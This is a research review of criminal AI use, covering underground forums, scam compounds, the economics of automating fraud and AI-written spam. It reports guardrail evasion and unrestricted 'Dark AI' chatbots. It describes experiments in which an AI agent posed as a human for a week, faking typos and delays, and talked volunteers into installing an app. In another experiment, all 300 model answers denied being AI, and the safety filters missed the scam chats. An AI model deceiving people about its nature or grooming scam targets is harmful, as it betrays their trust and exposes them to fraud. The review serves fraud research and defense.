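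Hughes and colleagues took their data from CrimeBB, a University of Cambridge collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels, covering over 15 years. They searched it for AI-related words and found 808,526 threads up to December 10, 2025. They kept the 97,895 that began in or after November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release. Many of these have little to do with AI, because the search words included "model" and "prompt".

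The researchers wanted to know where events fell between two hypothetical extremes. In the "Stand-Alone Complex", named after a science-fiction series, one person uses packaged software to run a whole automated gang. In "vibercrime", AI coding assistants spread widely but criminal businesses work much as before.

There were too many threads to read closely, so the researchers sampled them in three ways. They drew 300 threads at random, spread across forums and dates, and another 300 from groups of similar threads that a statistical topic model had identified. They also used an LLM running on their own computers to find 2,603 more threads that discussed AI-assisted coding and hacking. Two researchers analyzed the resulting 3,203 threads, and one of them also read over 20,000 further discussions.

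The LLM's selection was misleading on its own. About 80% of its picks were relevant, and they were longer and more detailed than the random threads. But almost all of them were about coding, because the researchers had asked for coding. The random and topic-based samples showed other uses of AI that were far more common and entirely absent from the LLM's selection. Anyone who searches forums for AI hacking will find some, and could easily get the wrong idea of what most members do with AI.

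### Where AI caught on

AI caught on in low-profit schemes that were already automated, such as search spam, in which operators fill websites with text, push them up Google's rankings and collect advertising money. From 2024, these operators complained of falling income. Web users were asking chatbots instead of searching, and Google had begun to show AI summaries above its results. The operators responded by using LLMs to produce more pages, hoping to make up in volume what they had lost per page, but the return per page falls again when everyone does this.

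Other schemes follow the same pattern. One forum guide tells readers to have ChatGPT outline and draft e-books on popular subjects, then edit them, add graphics and sell them. The work still takes hours of copying and pasting, and such methods often bring in only a few hundred dollars a week. Some members have tried to get chatbots to recommend their brands by planting material on the sites that chatbots draw on. One member reported owning over 30% of the sources a chatbot cited on a niche subject but gaining no traffic as a result.

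Criminals also used AI for romance scams and what the forums call "eWhoring", selling sexual chat while posing as someone else. Some sellers used it to talk to more people at once, and others to make a few conversations more convincing. It also helped with identity checks on social sites. One seller described answering messages in a cloned voice and reserving deepfaked video calls for customers who demanded the most proof.

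Even here, sellers complained about the market. Some thought their potential victims had either turned to chatbots for romance or become suspicious of anything that seemed automated. One member who worked with a real woman was advised to advertise that fact and charge more. If that advice is sound, cheap AI conversation makes human conversation more valuable, at least to customers who can tell the difference. These were small sellers, though, and a scam compound with hundreds of workers may face other limits.

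Hughes and colleagues found almost no discussion before 2026 of AI agents running the logistics of cybercrime, such as managing networks of hijacked computers, operating booter services or cashing out. They also found no market for such agents.

### Coding help for people who can already code

Forum members who could already program reported the clearest benefits from AI coding tools, but the benefits were modest. They used chatbots for generic tasks, much as they had used search engines and cheat sheets. Many of the most positive reports were about legitimate jobs or hobby projects. One member had spent an hour trying ten scripts to sort email, then got a working one from ChatGPT on the first attempt.

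Novices gained little from AI. Experienced members pointed out that someone who doesn't understand code can't tell which part has failed or properly ask the chatbot to fix it. Novices also had less need of AI because the forums already offered plenty of working scripts, some free. The researchers saw no credible account of anyone using an LLM to find a new vulnerability or meaningfully improve malware. When one member posted a tutorial on disguising malware with AI, another mocked the result as little challenge for security analysts.

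Some skilled members worried that the tools were weakening their skills. One had planned to give AI only the dull, repetitive code, but then decided that writing that code had kept their skills sharp.

These accounts are self-reports, and Hughes and colleagues warn that people are bad at estimating their own productivity. Most of them also concern the models of 2023 to 2025, which made more mistakes that someone had to catch. Users should need less expertise as the tools improve, so this part of the study is likely to become outdated first.

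### The market in criminal AI tools

From 2023, sellers advertised chatbots that they said had no guardrails or had extra training for crime. WormGPT became the best known. Hughes and colleagues, who call these products "Dark AI", found many requests for free access but hardly any reports of success. No more than about 25 threads mentioned WormGPT at any time. People who claimed to have built one much-publicized product withdrew it, saying it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". The researchers suspect that people played with such tools mostly as a shared pastime that let them feel like hackers.

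Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026), in *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, analyzed more than 160 forum conversations from a seven-month period. Hughes and colleagues consider the results similar to their own, in that forum members mostly tried to adapt mainstream AI and had very little success with custom criminal products. Paquette works for Flare Systems, the company behind a threat-intelligence platform, so this study is less independent of the security industry than theirs. According to Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows*, WormGPT accounted for 26% of the product mentions in those conversations, FraudGPT 18% and DarkGPT 16%. Many products resold access to a mainstream model. Buyers quarreled with sellers over quality, and services often disappeared quickly.

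Security companies describe a more active trade. Rapid7 reports subscriptions, private customer support, delivery through the messaging app Telegram and a growing resale market for stolen AI accounts. FraudGPT cost a few hundred dollars a month when it appeared in 2023, and Rapid7 puts the price of professional-grade systems in the thousands. But Rapid7 sells protection against such threats, and it doesn't count buyers or sales. It relies largely on advertisements and price lists, which are only evidence of attempts to sell. Rapid7 also calls the market volatile and heavily affected by hype.

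Security companies and academics mostly agree about what is for sale. ReliaQuest, another security company, argues that sellers concentrate on access to existing models because building a good offensive AI tool is expensive and the result is unreliable. The main disagreement is about how much AI helps beginners. Rapid7 says that FraudGPT lets entry-level scammers run polished campaigns in other languages, while Hughes and colleagues see little reduction in the skill needed. Both could be right, because Rapid7 is mainly describing fraudulent text, which a scammer can judge without understanding code, and Hughes and colleagues are mainly describing code itself.

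Some sellers find it easiest to scam other offenders. Hughes and colleagues saw a notable rise in 2026 in scams that offered cheap access to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and delivered nothing.

### What guardrails do

Hughes and colleagues found, to their surprise, "compelling evidence" that guardrails hinder criminal use. From late 2024, forum members complained that ways of defeating the guardrails on mainstream chatbots had become hard to find and usually stopped working within a few days or a week. Members who turned to open-weight models, which run outside the developer's monitoring, got slower and weaker tools. Determined offenders still got through, but a business that has to rebuild its methods every week has trouble growing. The researchers think this difficulty has kept some kinds of abuse from reaching a large scale.

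Prices may be another measure. In 2023, one forum seller charged $1 for each sexualized image of a real woman made without her consent. Such a service can find customers only while people have trouble making the images themselves, so Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking these prices to gauge how well guardrails work. Prices could also fall because more sellers entered the market, so the number of sellers would need tracking too.

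The complaints come from people who failed, and those who succeeded had little reason to post. Guardrails also do little to stop requests that look innocent, such as debugging an ordinary script or writing a friendly message, which are the uses forum members found most helpful. Guardrails probably slow the novice who openly asks for malware more than they slow a competent programmer or a romance scammer. The weakness of open-weight models is only a temporary protection, because those models keep improving.

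### What changed in 2026

Hughes and colleagues later extended the data to July 10, 2026, which brought the total to 175,290 threads. The total had reached 97,895 after three years, then grew by more than 77,000 in seven months. This suggests a surge in talk about AI, though changes in the collection's coverage could also have contributed. The researchers read 575 threads for the update.

From January, forum members, like legitimate programmers, adopted Claude for "vibe coding", in which a person describes a program and the AI writes it. Most members used it for the ordinary software a criminal business needs rather than for malware. Beginners still complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it, and many more people now complained about programs that had become impossible to maintain.

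Forum users also began to discuss agents, mainly for running bots and for tedious administration. An agent that keeps servers running and answers customers could save a booter operator more time than one that writes new attack code.

AI did not make most forum members noticeably richer, which is what one would expect when every rival gets the same tool. Hughes and colleagues describe AI coding as a new baseline rather than a gold rush. Members announced finished AI-assisted projects and then complained that they couldn't make money from them. Prices for software work fell, and some members who discussed their finances were supplementing their fraud income with low-paid manual jobs.

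In a University of Edinburgh statement of May 2026, Collier, one of the researchers, tells industry "don't panic yet". Collier sees a more immediate danger in companies and the public adopting poorly secured AI systems, which criminals could then attack with little skill. That may well be true, but the forums provide almost no evidence for it. Apart from some talk of badly built websites, Hughes and colleagues found no practical discussion of attacking other people's AI.

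### Could layoffs supply new offenders?

Many forum members have legitimate jobs in IT, and from mid-2025 they became more anxious about losing them. Threads about AI and employment increased sharply. One freelance web developer complained that the market had filled with people who generated a few projects with AI and then advertised themselves as experienced professionals. Hughes and colleagues suggest that layoffs and a weak job market could push skilled developers into fraud and cybercrime, and that this may become AI's most important effect on the underground.

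The mechanism is plausible because well-paid legitimate work has long kept talented people out of crime, so a slump in that work would lead some of them into it. Laid-off developers would also be well placed to use AI, since evidence from the forums suggests that people who already have skills benefit most. A criminal group that used to have trouble hiring a competent programmer might get one who also has a capable AI assistant.

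Developers who lose legitimate work to AI may find that it has also lowered the price of criminal programming. Forum members already report falling prices. If a criminal business is limited by its supply of mules or accounts, another programmer adds little to its income. New arrivals might then increase competition among offenders more than they increase crime. They would matter most to groups that need custom software and people they can trust, such as ransomware groups.

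So far, the evidence consists of worried forum posts, and nobody has counted how many developers have turned to cybercrime. Some posters were already using the forums and involved in fraud, so their anxiety is weak evidence about developers who have never visited such a forum. Tracking work histories in dark-web résumés over several years would be a better test, although applicants can lie about their experience.

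### How much silence proves

Hughes and colleagues rely heavily on what they did not find. They argue that if AI were transforming hacking, someone on the forums would be selling the tools, prompts or lessons. Forum sellers advertise anything fashionable, and a member who could demonstrate a breakthrough would win customers and status. Members did discuss AI at length where it proved useful, as in search spam.

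This argument is reasonable when applied to people who make money by selling to other forum members. It is weaker for people who make money from victims, because publishing a good method invites competitors. The researchers acknowledge that they could not observe invite-only groups or private conversations, and that some communities may have moved to Discord or Telegram. Lusthaus (2025) describes many offenders as working in what are effectively firms, including DarkSide and REvil, the groups behind the 2021 ransomware attacks on Colonial Pipeline and Kaseya. A firm can develop an AI tool for its own staff and never mention it in public. Extortion campaigns run largely by AI could also leave no trace on an open forum.

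Discussion of automated article writing peaked early and then declined steadily. Hughes and colleagues think this may be because the methods worked, so members no longer needed to talk about them. Discussion of hacking tools never had an early peak, so the same explanation may not apply to them. Still, the example shows that the number of threads is a poor measure of use.

In *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) provide a separate check using data from Dread, a large English-language dark web forum. They collected 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from nine fraud-related communities between February 2018 and January 2026, grouped the communities by their role in fraud, and counted mentions of 32 AI-related terms.

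| Role in fraud | Posts and comments | AI mentions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking tools and skills | 65,332 | 682 | 1.04% |
| Obtaining stolen card data | 102,059 | 96 | 0.09% |
| Fraud techniques | 171,290 | 286 | 0.17% |
| Forged identity documents | 16,645 | 30 | 0.18% |
| Exploiting bank accounts | 6,467 | 3 | 0.05% |
| Laundering and cash-out | 11,231 | 5 | 0.04% |

Members of the cash-out community mentioned AI five times. At the hacking community's rate, they would have mentioned it about 117 times. This fits the idea that AI has so far done little to help with cashing out, the stage that limits many thefts. But the figures measure talk rather than use, and people in a hacking community would discuss new software anyway. AI had also become a routine topic in the hacking community, since posts about it drew no more replies than other posts.

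Sundriyal and colleagues also report that AI was first mentioned in the banking community 18 months after ChatGPT's release, and in the cash-out community after 27 months. They offer these gaps as a preliminary estimate of how much warning investigators might get by watching the hacking discussions. The 18-month figure is too unreliable for that. If the banking community's three mentions fell at random over three years, the first would come that late about one time in eight. For the cash-out community's five mentions and 27-month gap, the chance is about one in a thousand, so luck is unlikely to explain the gap unless several of the mentions came from the same conversation.

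Cash-out posts drew the most replies on Dread, with a median of four comments, compared with two for posts about bank accounts or forged documents. Sundriyal and colleagues suggest that every laundering problem is different, depending on the source of the money, the country and the tools available, and that a mistake can freeze the funds or expose the launderer. They think that if AI finds substantial practical use in this trade, it will appear among launderers first, which is in tension with their advice to watch hackers for early warning. They can't tell whether the absence of AI among launderers reflects a real limit, a delay or discretion. A launderer who had found a good use for AI would risk more by describing it in public than a programmer would.

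## How much of the work in scam compounds has AI taken over?

Interviews with 145 scam compound insiders suggest that AI now helps with most of the writing but has fully taken over very little of the scam. Research on open forums tends to miss these compounds, so the best evidence comes from people who have worked inside them. Gressel and colleagues conducted the interviews between 2022 and 2025. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, mostly survivors of trafficking, and the other 30 were senior or specialist figures such as team leaders, smugglers, money launderers and AI specialists.

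The researchers found many of these people through charities and survivor networks, so the sample leans toward people who got out. Some had left before the newest tools arrived.

### How much of the work is conversation

Gressel and colleagues call the three stages of a romance-baiting scam the "hook" (first contact and screening), the "line" (building trust) and the "sinker" (taking the money).

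The researchers worked out how one division of about 300 people in Myanmar split its work, using insiders' accounts, floor plans that trafficking victims drew from memory, and staffing data that human resources staff confirmed. The hook and line stages occupied 87% of the staff. The remaining 13% handled the sinker stage, management, money laundering and the technical systems.

The study's most quoted figure, 87%, is the share of people in a single division whose work consists of scripted text conversation, which an LLM could plausibly do. It doesn't measure how much of the work AI has taken over.

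Even if AI took over all of that conversation, the number of senior staff would still limit the division's income. In a division of 300, the 13% comes to 39 people, and only some of them extract money. If AI delivered ten times as many trusting victims, the syndicate would have to train more people for the final stage or ignore the victims with less to lose. Gressel and colleagues expect people to keep doing the final stage even as AI takes over the earlier ones. It requires improvising when a victim resists, and a mistake can waste weeks of preparation.

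### What compound workers use AI for

The researchers began asking about AI in late 2024, and the 34 insiders who reported daily use of ChatGPT described a copy-and-paste routine. Workers use it to rewrite rough drafts in a particular voice, such as an "upper-class professional", translate messages into languages including Arabic, Spanish and French, and draft replies based on the victim's earlier messages. Most connect through a VPN, a service that disguises a user's location. Managers told them to avoid Chinese models for fear of government surveillance. Compounds also routinely use face-swapping software in brief video calls to reassure victims that the person in the photographs exists.

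Attempts to go further were less common. Fewer than 35% of the 34 described practices such as having an LLM vary the opening "wrong number" text or letting one worker use an LLM to answer several victims at once. There were reports of LLMs automating first contact, but none of an AI handling the whole trust-building stage.

Of the uses in this list, translation probably comes closest to replacing workers, because a worker no longer has to know the victim's language. The other routine uses augment workers' labor.

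These interviews ended in 2025, and AI has improved a great deal since. More recently, Eric Huber, who investigates fraud for TD Bank, demonstrated some of the compounds' software at a security conference in August 2026. *Research reveals how criminal gangs are using AI to improve financial scams* (Witts, 2026) describes an app called Editone. A worker loads the victim's profile and a made-up persona into it to get more convincing replies. Another app resembles sales teams' customer-management software. It tracks how far each victim has progressed and sets daily contact targets, and workers who miss them face punishment. Huber stressed that the tools "help some poor person do the scamming" and don't automate it.

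Other coverage of the same talk sounds more alarming. *AI Sends Global Crime Syndicates into Fraud Nirvana* (Seals, 2026) focuses on a kit that Nigerian scam rings use to get past identity checks with forged documents and deepfaked selfies. The kit could make it easier to open accounts, but it doesn't replace the person who chats with the victim.

Huber's evidence covers only products that specialist suppliers offer to scam gangs. It could miss an agent capable of replacing a syndicate's workers, because a syndicate that had built one would have little reason to sell it. Still, the security company Group-IB gives a similar account of scam call centers. Some already combine synthetic voices, AI that answers incoming calls and live coaching from an LLM, but they rely on people for the critical stages.

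### Can an AI build trust over a week?

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether AI could do the part of the job it apparently hasn't taken over. They recruited volunteers from a university community and told them the study was about how people form relationships online. For seven days, each volunteer spent at least 15 minutes a day chatting on WhatsApp with each of two partners. One was a member of the university's staff. The volunteers didn't know that the other was an AI agent, built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Both partners followed a plan based on scammers' playbooks but kept the conversation platonic.

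An ordinary chatbot would have given itself away by answering instantly in long, flawless paragraphs and never writing first. The agent therefore split its replies into short bursts, added small typos and waited before sending. After a long silence, it wrote again if the volunteer seemed open to more conversation. It also summarized each day's chat for later reference. It still made mistakes, including forgetting a volunteer's name, but the volunteers accepted excuses such as forgetfulness.

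Twenty-two people completed the week. On average, they trusted the AI more than the human partner (p = 0.007, meaning a gap this large would arise less than 1% of the time if there were no real difference). The AI's advantage was clearest in emotional trust and weaker in how reliable the partner seemed. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of volunteers, and the human persuaded 18%.

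Of the 22 volunteers, ten obeyed the AI and four obeyed the human. The strength of that evidence depends on how many people agreed to both requests. If all four who obeyed the human also obeyed the AI, a standard test for paired answers gives p = 0.03. If none of them did, it gives p = 0.18, which is easily compatible with chance. The requests also differed, since the human recommended a puzzle app and the AI a productivity app, each with its own pretext, so some volunteers may have preferred one app.

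The human partners were also weaker competition for the agent than real scammers would be. They had six hours of training, while a compound worker may have months of practice and faces violence for failing. The experiment also didn't compare the agent with a worker who already uses ChatGPT, a comparison a syndicate would make when deciding whether to automate.

The volunteers had agreed to keep talking for a week, whereas a real target can stop replying at any time. Installing a free app is also a much smaller commitment than sending a stranger one's savings. On the other hand, the volunteers were probably more familiar with technology than typical victims, and the models are now old.

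When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly picked which one. The researchers attribute this to hindsight, because almost everyone who had doubts during the week had dismissed them. The signs may also have been noticeable once people knew to look for them, in which case a warning early in a relationship might help.

The experiment is fairly good evidence that an AI could already pose as a friendly stranger for a week in early 2025, but much weaker evidence that a syndicate would take in more money by using one.

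### Persuading people to give money

A larger study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), measured actual payments. Participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children after a text conversation. Some talked to Claude Opus 4.6, which tried to persuade them with facts about what a donation achieves. Others talked to one of 18 professional canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the same charity. A control group chatted about something unrelated.

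The AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence over the control group, compared with about 7 pence for the canvassers. The experiment had 2,888 participants, so these results are very unlikely to be due to chance. The AI mostly got donors to give more. The share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers.

Giving a £1 windfall to a well-known charity is very easy. The AI's advantage may also depend on long, rapid replies, which a romance scammer posing as a lonely businesswoman can't plausibly send. In related experiments on political opinions, the AI wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while champion debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practiced against it. But a bot that only matched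 champion debaters would still probably argue better than most people recruited into the compounds through fake job advertisements.

In the political experiments, inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and people could barely tell which partner was making things up. These results would also help a fraudster.

About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. That matters less to a romance scammer than to a charity, because the scammer keeps talking to the victim until the victim's money runs out.

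### Why safety filters missed the scam

Companies that run commercial models could, in principle, disrupt the syndicates that depend on them. Gressel and colleagues therefore tested two kinds of safeguard. In the first test, they told GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 to keep up a human persona, then asked whether they were AI. They used five versions of the question, each repeated 20 times for each model. All 300 answers maintained the pretense.

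They then tested three message filters that companies offer to developers: Meta's Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's Moderation API and Google's Perspective. Ethics rules prevented them from sending real victims' chats to outside companies, so they had GPT-4.1 write 250 seven-day conversations covering the hook and line stages. Experts in romance baiting reviewed 40% of these for realism.

The paper's headline detection rate is 0.0%. OpenAI's filter flagged 18.8% of conversations, Llama Guard 2.0% and Perspective 1.6%, but the researchers read the flagged messages and judged every one to be a false alarm. One filter had classified a joke about rooting for someone's awkwardness as harassment.

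The filters failed because the messages were friendly. OpenAI's and Google's tools screen mainly for abuse and other harmful speech. Llama Guard also screens for fraud, and it caught 97.6% of a set of fake tax scams, which contained threats and urgent demands. A romance-baiting chat contains neither until the sinker stage, which a person is likely to handle without the AI. This fits the evidence from forums that guardrails do little to stop requests that look innocent.

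The false alarms may still contain some information. OpenAI's filter flagged 47 of the 250 romance-baiting conversations but only one of 250 ordinary ones. If that difference held in real use, a flagged conversation would be much more likely than average to be a scam. But if 1 conversation in 1,000 were romance baiting, only about 1 in 22 flagged conversations would be a scam. The ordinary chats may also have been less flirtatious, which would exaggerate the difference.

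A company that runs a chatbot can look at an account's messages together. An account that drafts affectionate replies to 20 people under the same false biography looks suspicious, even if each reply is harmless. Gressel and colleagues recommend a similar kind of detection, which would follow a whole conversation and look for rapid intimacy followed by talk of money. They didn't test the companies' own monitoring of accounts, so their results don't show how much of this detection already happens.

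### Is a trafficked worker cheaper than an AI?

Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that cost was the main obstacle to full automation, because trafficked labor was still cheaper than running an LLM. The paper gives no figures, but a rough calculation shows when this would be true.

Let W be the full monthly cost of a worker, n the number of conversations the worker keeps going at once, and A the monthly cost of having an AI run one conversation. The AI is cheaper when

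**A < W / n**

Some inputs for W and n are available. Global Issues' *Digital tools fuel a new era of human trafficking, UN report reveals* (2026) cites a UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) report that puts recruitment fees at $500 to $7,000 per worker. Myanmar Witness' *Scam Compounds in Myanmar* (2026), an investigation based on satellite images and social media, describes workers who operate 4 to 22 phones in 18-hour shifts for little or no pay.

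The table below assumes 20 conversations per worker and spreads the recruitment fee over a year. The figures for pay and upkeep are guesses.

| Monthly cost | Low-cost worker | High-cost worker |
|---|---|---|
| Pay, food, housing and guards | $250 | $900 |
| Recruitment fee, spread over 12 months | $42 | $583 |
| Total per worker | $292 | $1,483 |
| Cost per conversation | $15 | $74 |

To estimate the AI's cost, suppose that each conversation needs 50 replies a day. This is near the limit of what a person could do, since a worker with 20 conversations would have to send about one message a minute throughout an 18-hour shift. LLM companies charge by the token, a unit a little shorter than a word. Assume that the agent reads 6,000 tokens of instructions and past messages for each reply and writes 100. At $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, typical prices for a leading model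 in early 2025, each reply costs about 2 cents and each conversation about $29 a month.

On these assumptions, the AI cost twice as much as the cheapest workers and less than half as much as the most expensive ones. It cost the same as a worker at $585 a month. So the insiders could have been right about their own compounds in early 2025, though not necessarily about all compounds.

That comparison goes out of date quickly. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, the $29 conversation would cost $2.25 a year later and 17 cents a year after that. To compete, a worker with 20 conversations would have to cost under $45 a month after one year and under $4 a month after two, which is less than the cost of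 the worker's food.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other estimates of the price decline, ranging from about threefold a year, on one set of competition math problems, to 1,000-fold. Even a threefold fall would bring the AI's cost below $10 per conversation after one year, less than the cheapest worker in the table. Prices won't fall this quickly for someone who always buys the newest model, but the 2025 experiment suggests that friendly chat doesn't require it.

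If the insiders' explanation were complete, compounds should have started replacing their chat workers by now. The cost of text is probably no longer the main obstacle. Scammers also have to replace banned accounts, and Gressel and colleagues report that the identity documents for a social media profile cost $70 to $100. If automated behavior got one more profile banned, the loss would exceed the cost of two years of AI conversation at $2.25 a month. A syndicate also needs engineers to build and repair the agent. If it already holds hundreds of workers, it has already paid their recruitment fees, so replacing them would save only their upkeep, plus whatever it could get by selling them to another compound.

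### Why better persuasion may matter more than cheaper labor

Wages also make up a small part of a compound's revenue. *The Crime & Justice Quarterly* (2026), published by the UN crime research institute UNICRI, cites UN human rights office estimates of $64 billion in revenue worldwide and at least 300,000 workers. That is at most about $213,000 per worker per year, or $18,000 a month. The true figure could be much lower, because the two estimates may not cover the same operations. But even if revenue per worker were a third as high, about $6,000 a month, the high-cost worker in the table would cost only a quarter of it.

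If that worker brings in $18,000 a month, replacing them with a free AI would save about 8% of revenue. If the AI also brought in 10% less than the worker, the syndicate would lose money. A tool that made the same worker 10% more successful would be worth $1,800 a month, more than the worker's entire cost. This could explain why syndicates have readily adopted AI to assist workers but remain cautious about replacing them. Their next step therefore depends mostly on whether an AI agent working alone brings in as much as a worker with an AI assistant, which nobody outside the compounds has measured.

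According to Seals, Interpol has concluded that AI-enhanced fraud is 4.5 times more profitable than traditional methods. AI may not have caused all of that difference, because the largest and best-organized gangs were probably among the first to use it, and they would have earned more anyway. If AI did cause all of it, the extra profit would matter far more than any saving on wages.

Calculations based on ordinary wages can also mislead. SmarterArticles' *The AI Fraud Factory* (2026) summarizes a study by Heiding and colleagues of automated phone scams. The modeled scam loses around $27 an hour with a caller paid the average American wage of $34.55, but is profitable with some AI voice models. The calls therefore bring in only $7 or $8 an hour. But the high-cost compound worker in the table, on 18-hour shifts, costs less than $3 an hour, so the scam would be profitable with that worker too.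 Cheap AI voices therefore change more for a lone scammer in a rich country, who previously had no affordable labor, than for a syndicate that relies on coercion.

### What has happened to the workers

It is hard to tell whether syndicates have used AI to cut staff or to pursue more victims. The 2026 reports from the UN and aid groups contain no clear sign of a shrinking workforce, and nobody seems to have published a count of victims per worker.

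Myanmar Witness cites a UN estimate from February 2026 of at least 300,000 people from 66 countries forced to work in online scams. In July, the International Organization for Migration, the UN's migration agency, warned of a sharp rise in trafficking into Asian scam centers. The Straits Times' *UN says human trafficking into Asian scam centres is surging* (2026) puts the number of workers in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos at up to 300,000. Since 300,000 is the minimum in one estimate and the maximum in the other, a 10% or 20% change in the workforce could easily go unnoticed.

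Official counts of detected trafficking victims are more exact but older. UN Geneva's *Poverty, conflict and climate fuel spike in trafficking victims* (2024) covers a UNODC report in which people trafficked to commit crimes rose from 1% of detected victims in 2016 to 8% in 2022. Desdemona Despair's *UN report* (2026) reprints a UNODC press release that puts the share at 8% again in 2024, with the total number of detected victims roughly steady. So the big increase came before ChatGPT, and the share was about the same two years later. But these figures include people forced into crimes other than scams, and they depend on how hard each country looks for victims.

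Individual compounds can still be enormous. *Inside a huge compound on Thailand-Cambodia border where 10,000 workers scammed people* (Wu, 2026) describes one the size of 150 American football fields, which Thailand's military showed to journalists in April.

Workers who disappear from one compound may be doing the same job elsewhere, so a fall in their number wouldn't prove that AI had replaced them. After Myanmar's military raided KK Park, one of the best-known compounds, in October 2025, Myanmar Witness saw job advertisements shift to Cambodia and new construction at more remote sites. *A World of Deceit* (Amerhauser and Goodwin, 2026) reports that scam centers operate from apartments, villas, small offices and prisons as well as from large compounds.

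Gressel and colleagues expect police raids to push syndicates toward AI, because software doesn't need dormitories that police can raid. This is reasonable if raids are effective, but Myanmar Witness reports that compound bosses received warnings and moved their operations nearby, which suggests that the pressure has been weaker than the prediction requires.

Some evidence suggests that AI has changed which workers the compounds want. Myanmar Witness found advertisements for "AI models", apparently people who act as the visible face of a scam, and many of these advertisements sought women. Translation software could also let traffickers target people who speak no foreign language, a much larger group. But recruiters still seem to value language skills. Advertisements for "chatting" jobs asked for Chinese and English, and the migration agency describes fake job offers aimed at educated English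 speakers.

For workers already in the compounds, the more immediate risk may be higher quotas. If an AI tool lets a worker handle twice as many conversations, managers can double the target and punish anyone who misses it. The customer-management software that Huber demonstrated already records contacts and progress. If police seized several years of those records, researchers could see whether victims per worker had increased, and whether the increase came when a compound introduced a new AI tool.

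A syndicate that no longer needed people to chat with scam targets might still have reasons to hold them. AI reduces what captives can earn by chatting without reducing what their families will pay for their release. Myanmar Witness collected reports of compounds demanding ransom from workers' families and selling workers who performed badly to other operators. One worker reportedly had to recruit two more people to be released.

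## Has AI spread faster in bulk email than in targeted impersonation?

AI has spread faster in bulk email, at least as a writing tool. *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran et al., 2025), by researchers at Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the email security company Barracuda, analyzed nearly 500,000 malicious emails that Barracuda had caught since February 2022. By April 2025, LLMs were writing at least 51% of the spam in this collection but only about 14% of the business email compromise messages. The share for business email compromise had nearly doubled from 7.6% a year earlier.

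### How to recognize an AI-written email

Nobody can be certain whether a person or an AI wrote a particular scam email, so the researchers relied on ChatGPT's release date. People almost certainly wrote the emails sent before November 2022, so the share of those emails flagged as AI text is a detector's false-positive rate. The researchers also tested the detectors on emails they had generated with LLMs. All three detectors showed a steady rise in AI text after ChatGPT's release, and the researchers based their estimates on the most precise one. They call the results conservative because a detector that rarely flags human text also misses some AI text.

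Suppose a detector catches a share t of AI-written emails and wrongly flags a share f of human ones. If the true AI share is s, the detector flags

o = ts + f(1 − s)

and the true share is therefore

s = (o − f) / (t − f)

If the detector hypothetically flagged 80% of AI-written emails (t) and 1% of human-written ones (f), the 51% of spam it flagged would imply a true AI share of 63%, and the 14% of business emails would imply 16%. Errors that affect both kinds of email equally therefore don't explain the gap. To explain all of it, the detector would have to miss almost three-quarters of the AI-written business emails while flagging all of the AI-written spam. It probably does miss more of the business emails, since a fraudulent request to an accountant may be only two lines long and contain little text to analyze, but a difference that large seems unlikely.

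The false-positive rate could also have risen since 2022 if people have picked up chatbots' phrasing. And "AI-written" includes emails that a person drafted and an LLM tidied up, which is augmentation rather than replacement.

### Why spammers adopted it first

Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) found that the AI-written emails were more formal and had fewer errors than the human ones, but were no more urgent. Hao, the lead author, says in Wang's *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds* (2025) that attackers mainly use AI to improve the writing and have not changed their strategies.

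Spammers also use LLMs to reword the same message many times. Barracuda compares this to marketers testing which version of an advertisement gets more clicks. Rewording also helps spam get past filters that look for copies of known messages. It costs very little, which explains how AI could write half of all spam even though spammers' margins are too thin to pay for an LLM call per email. A spammer who generates 500 versions and sends each to 100,000 people pays for only 500 versions, but all 50 million emails count as AI-written.

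Business email compromise takes more effort to research than to write. Asaf Cidon, who co-wrote the study, explains in Craig's *The Deepfake Scam Era Is Upon Us. Here's How to Get Ready* (2026) that the criminals often break into a company's network first and study its reporting lines, finances and current deals. An LLM can polish the request for a wire transfer, but somebody still has to find out which supplier is expecting a payment.

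Writing matters more when the offender doesn't speak the victim's language. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) cites the security company Proofpoint's view that generative AI has probably contributed to a global increase in business email compromise attempts, because it gets regional context and tone right as well as grammar. Most recipients in Barracuda's data lived in countries where English is widely spoken, so the 14% may be too low for countries where language used to be a barrier to foreign fraudsters.

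These percentages don't measure harm. The spam campaign Herley documented earned $0.000008 per email, so at that rate half a million AI-written spam emails would bring in $4, while business email compromise costs US companies billions of dollars a year. The percentages also count messages rather than offenders, so one large spammer who switches to an LLM can raise the spam figure by several points. The collection contains only emails that Barracuda caught, so if AI helps emails get past the filter, the most successful AI-written ones are missing.

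### Later counts disagree about the level

Hoxhunt, which trains employees to recognize phishing, counts the phishing emails that get past filters and that users report. Its *Phishing Trends Report* puts the AI-generated share at 1% to 4% for most of 2025, 56% in December and 40% in January 2026. SC Media's *AI phishing, malicious SVGs continues after surge over holidays* lists descriptive comments in an email's HTML, the code that controls its layout, among the signs of AI. Such comments suggest that AI wrote the code, but they are weak evidence that it wrote the message. If the makers of one popular phishing kit had rebuilt it with an AI coding tool, the share could have jumped within a month without their customers changing anything.

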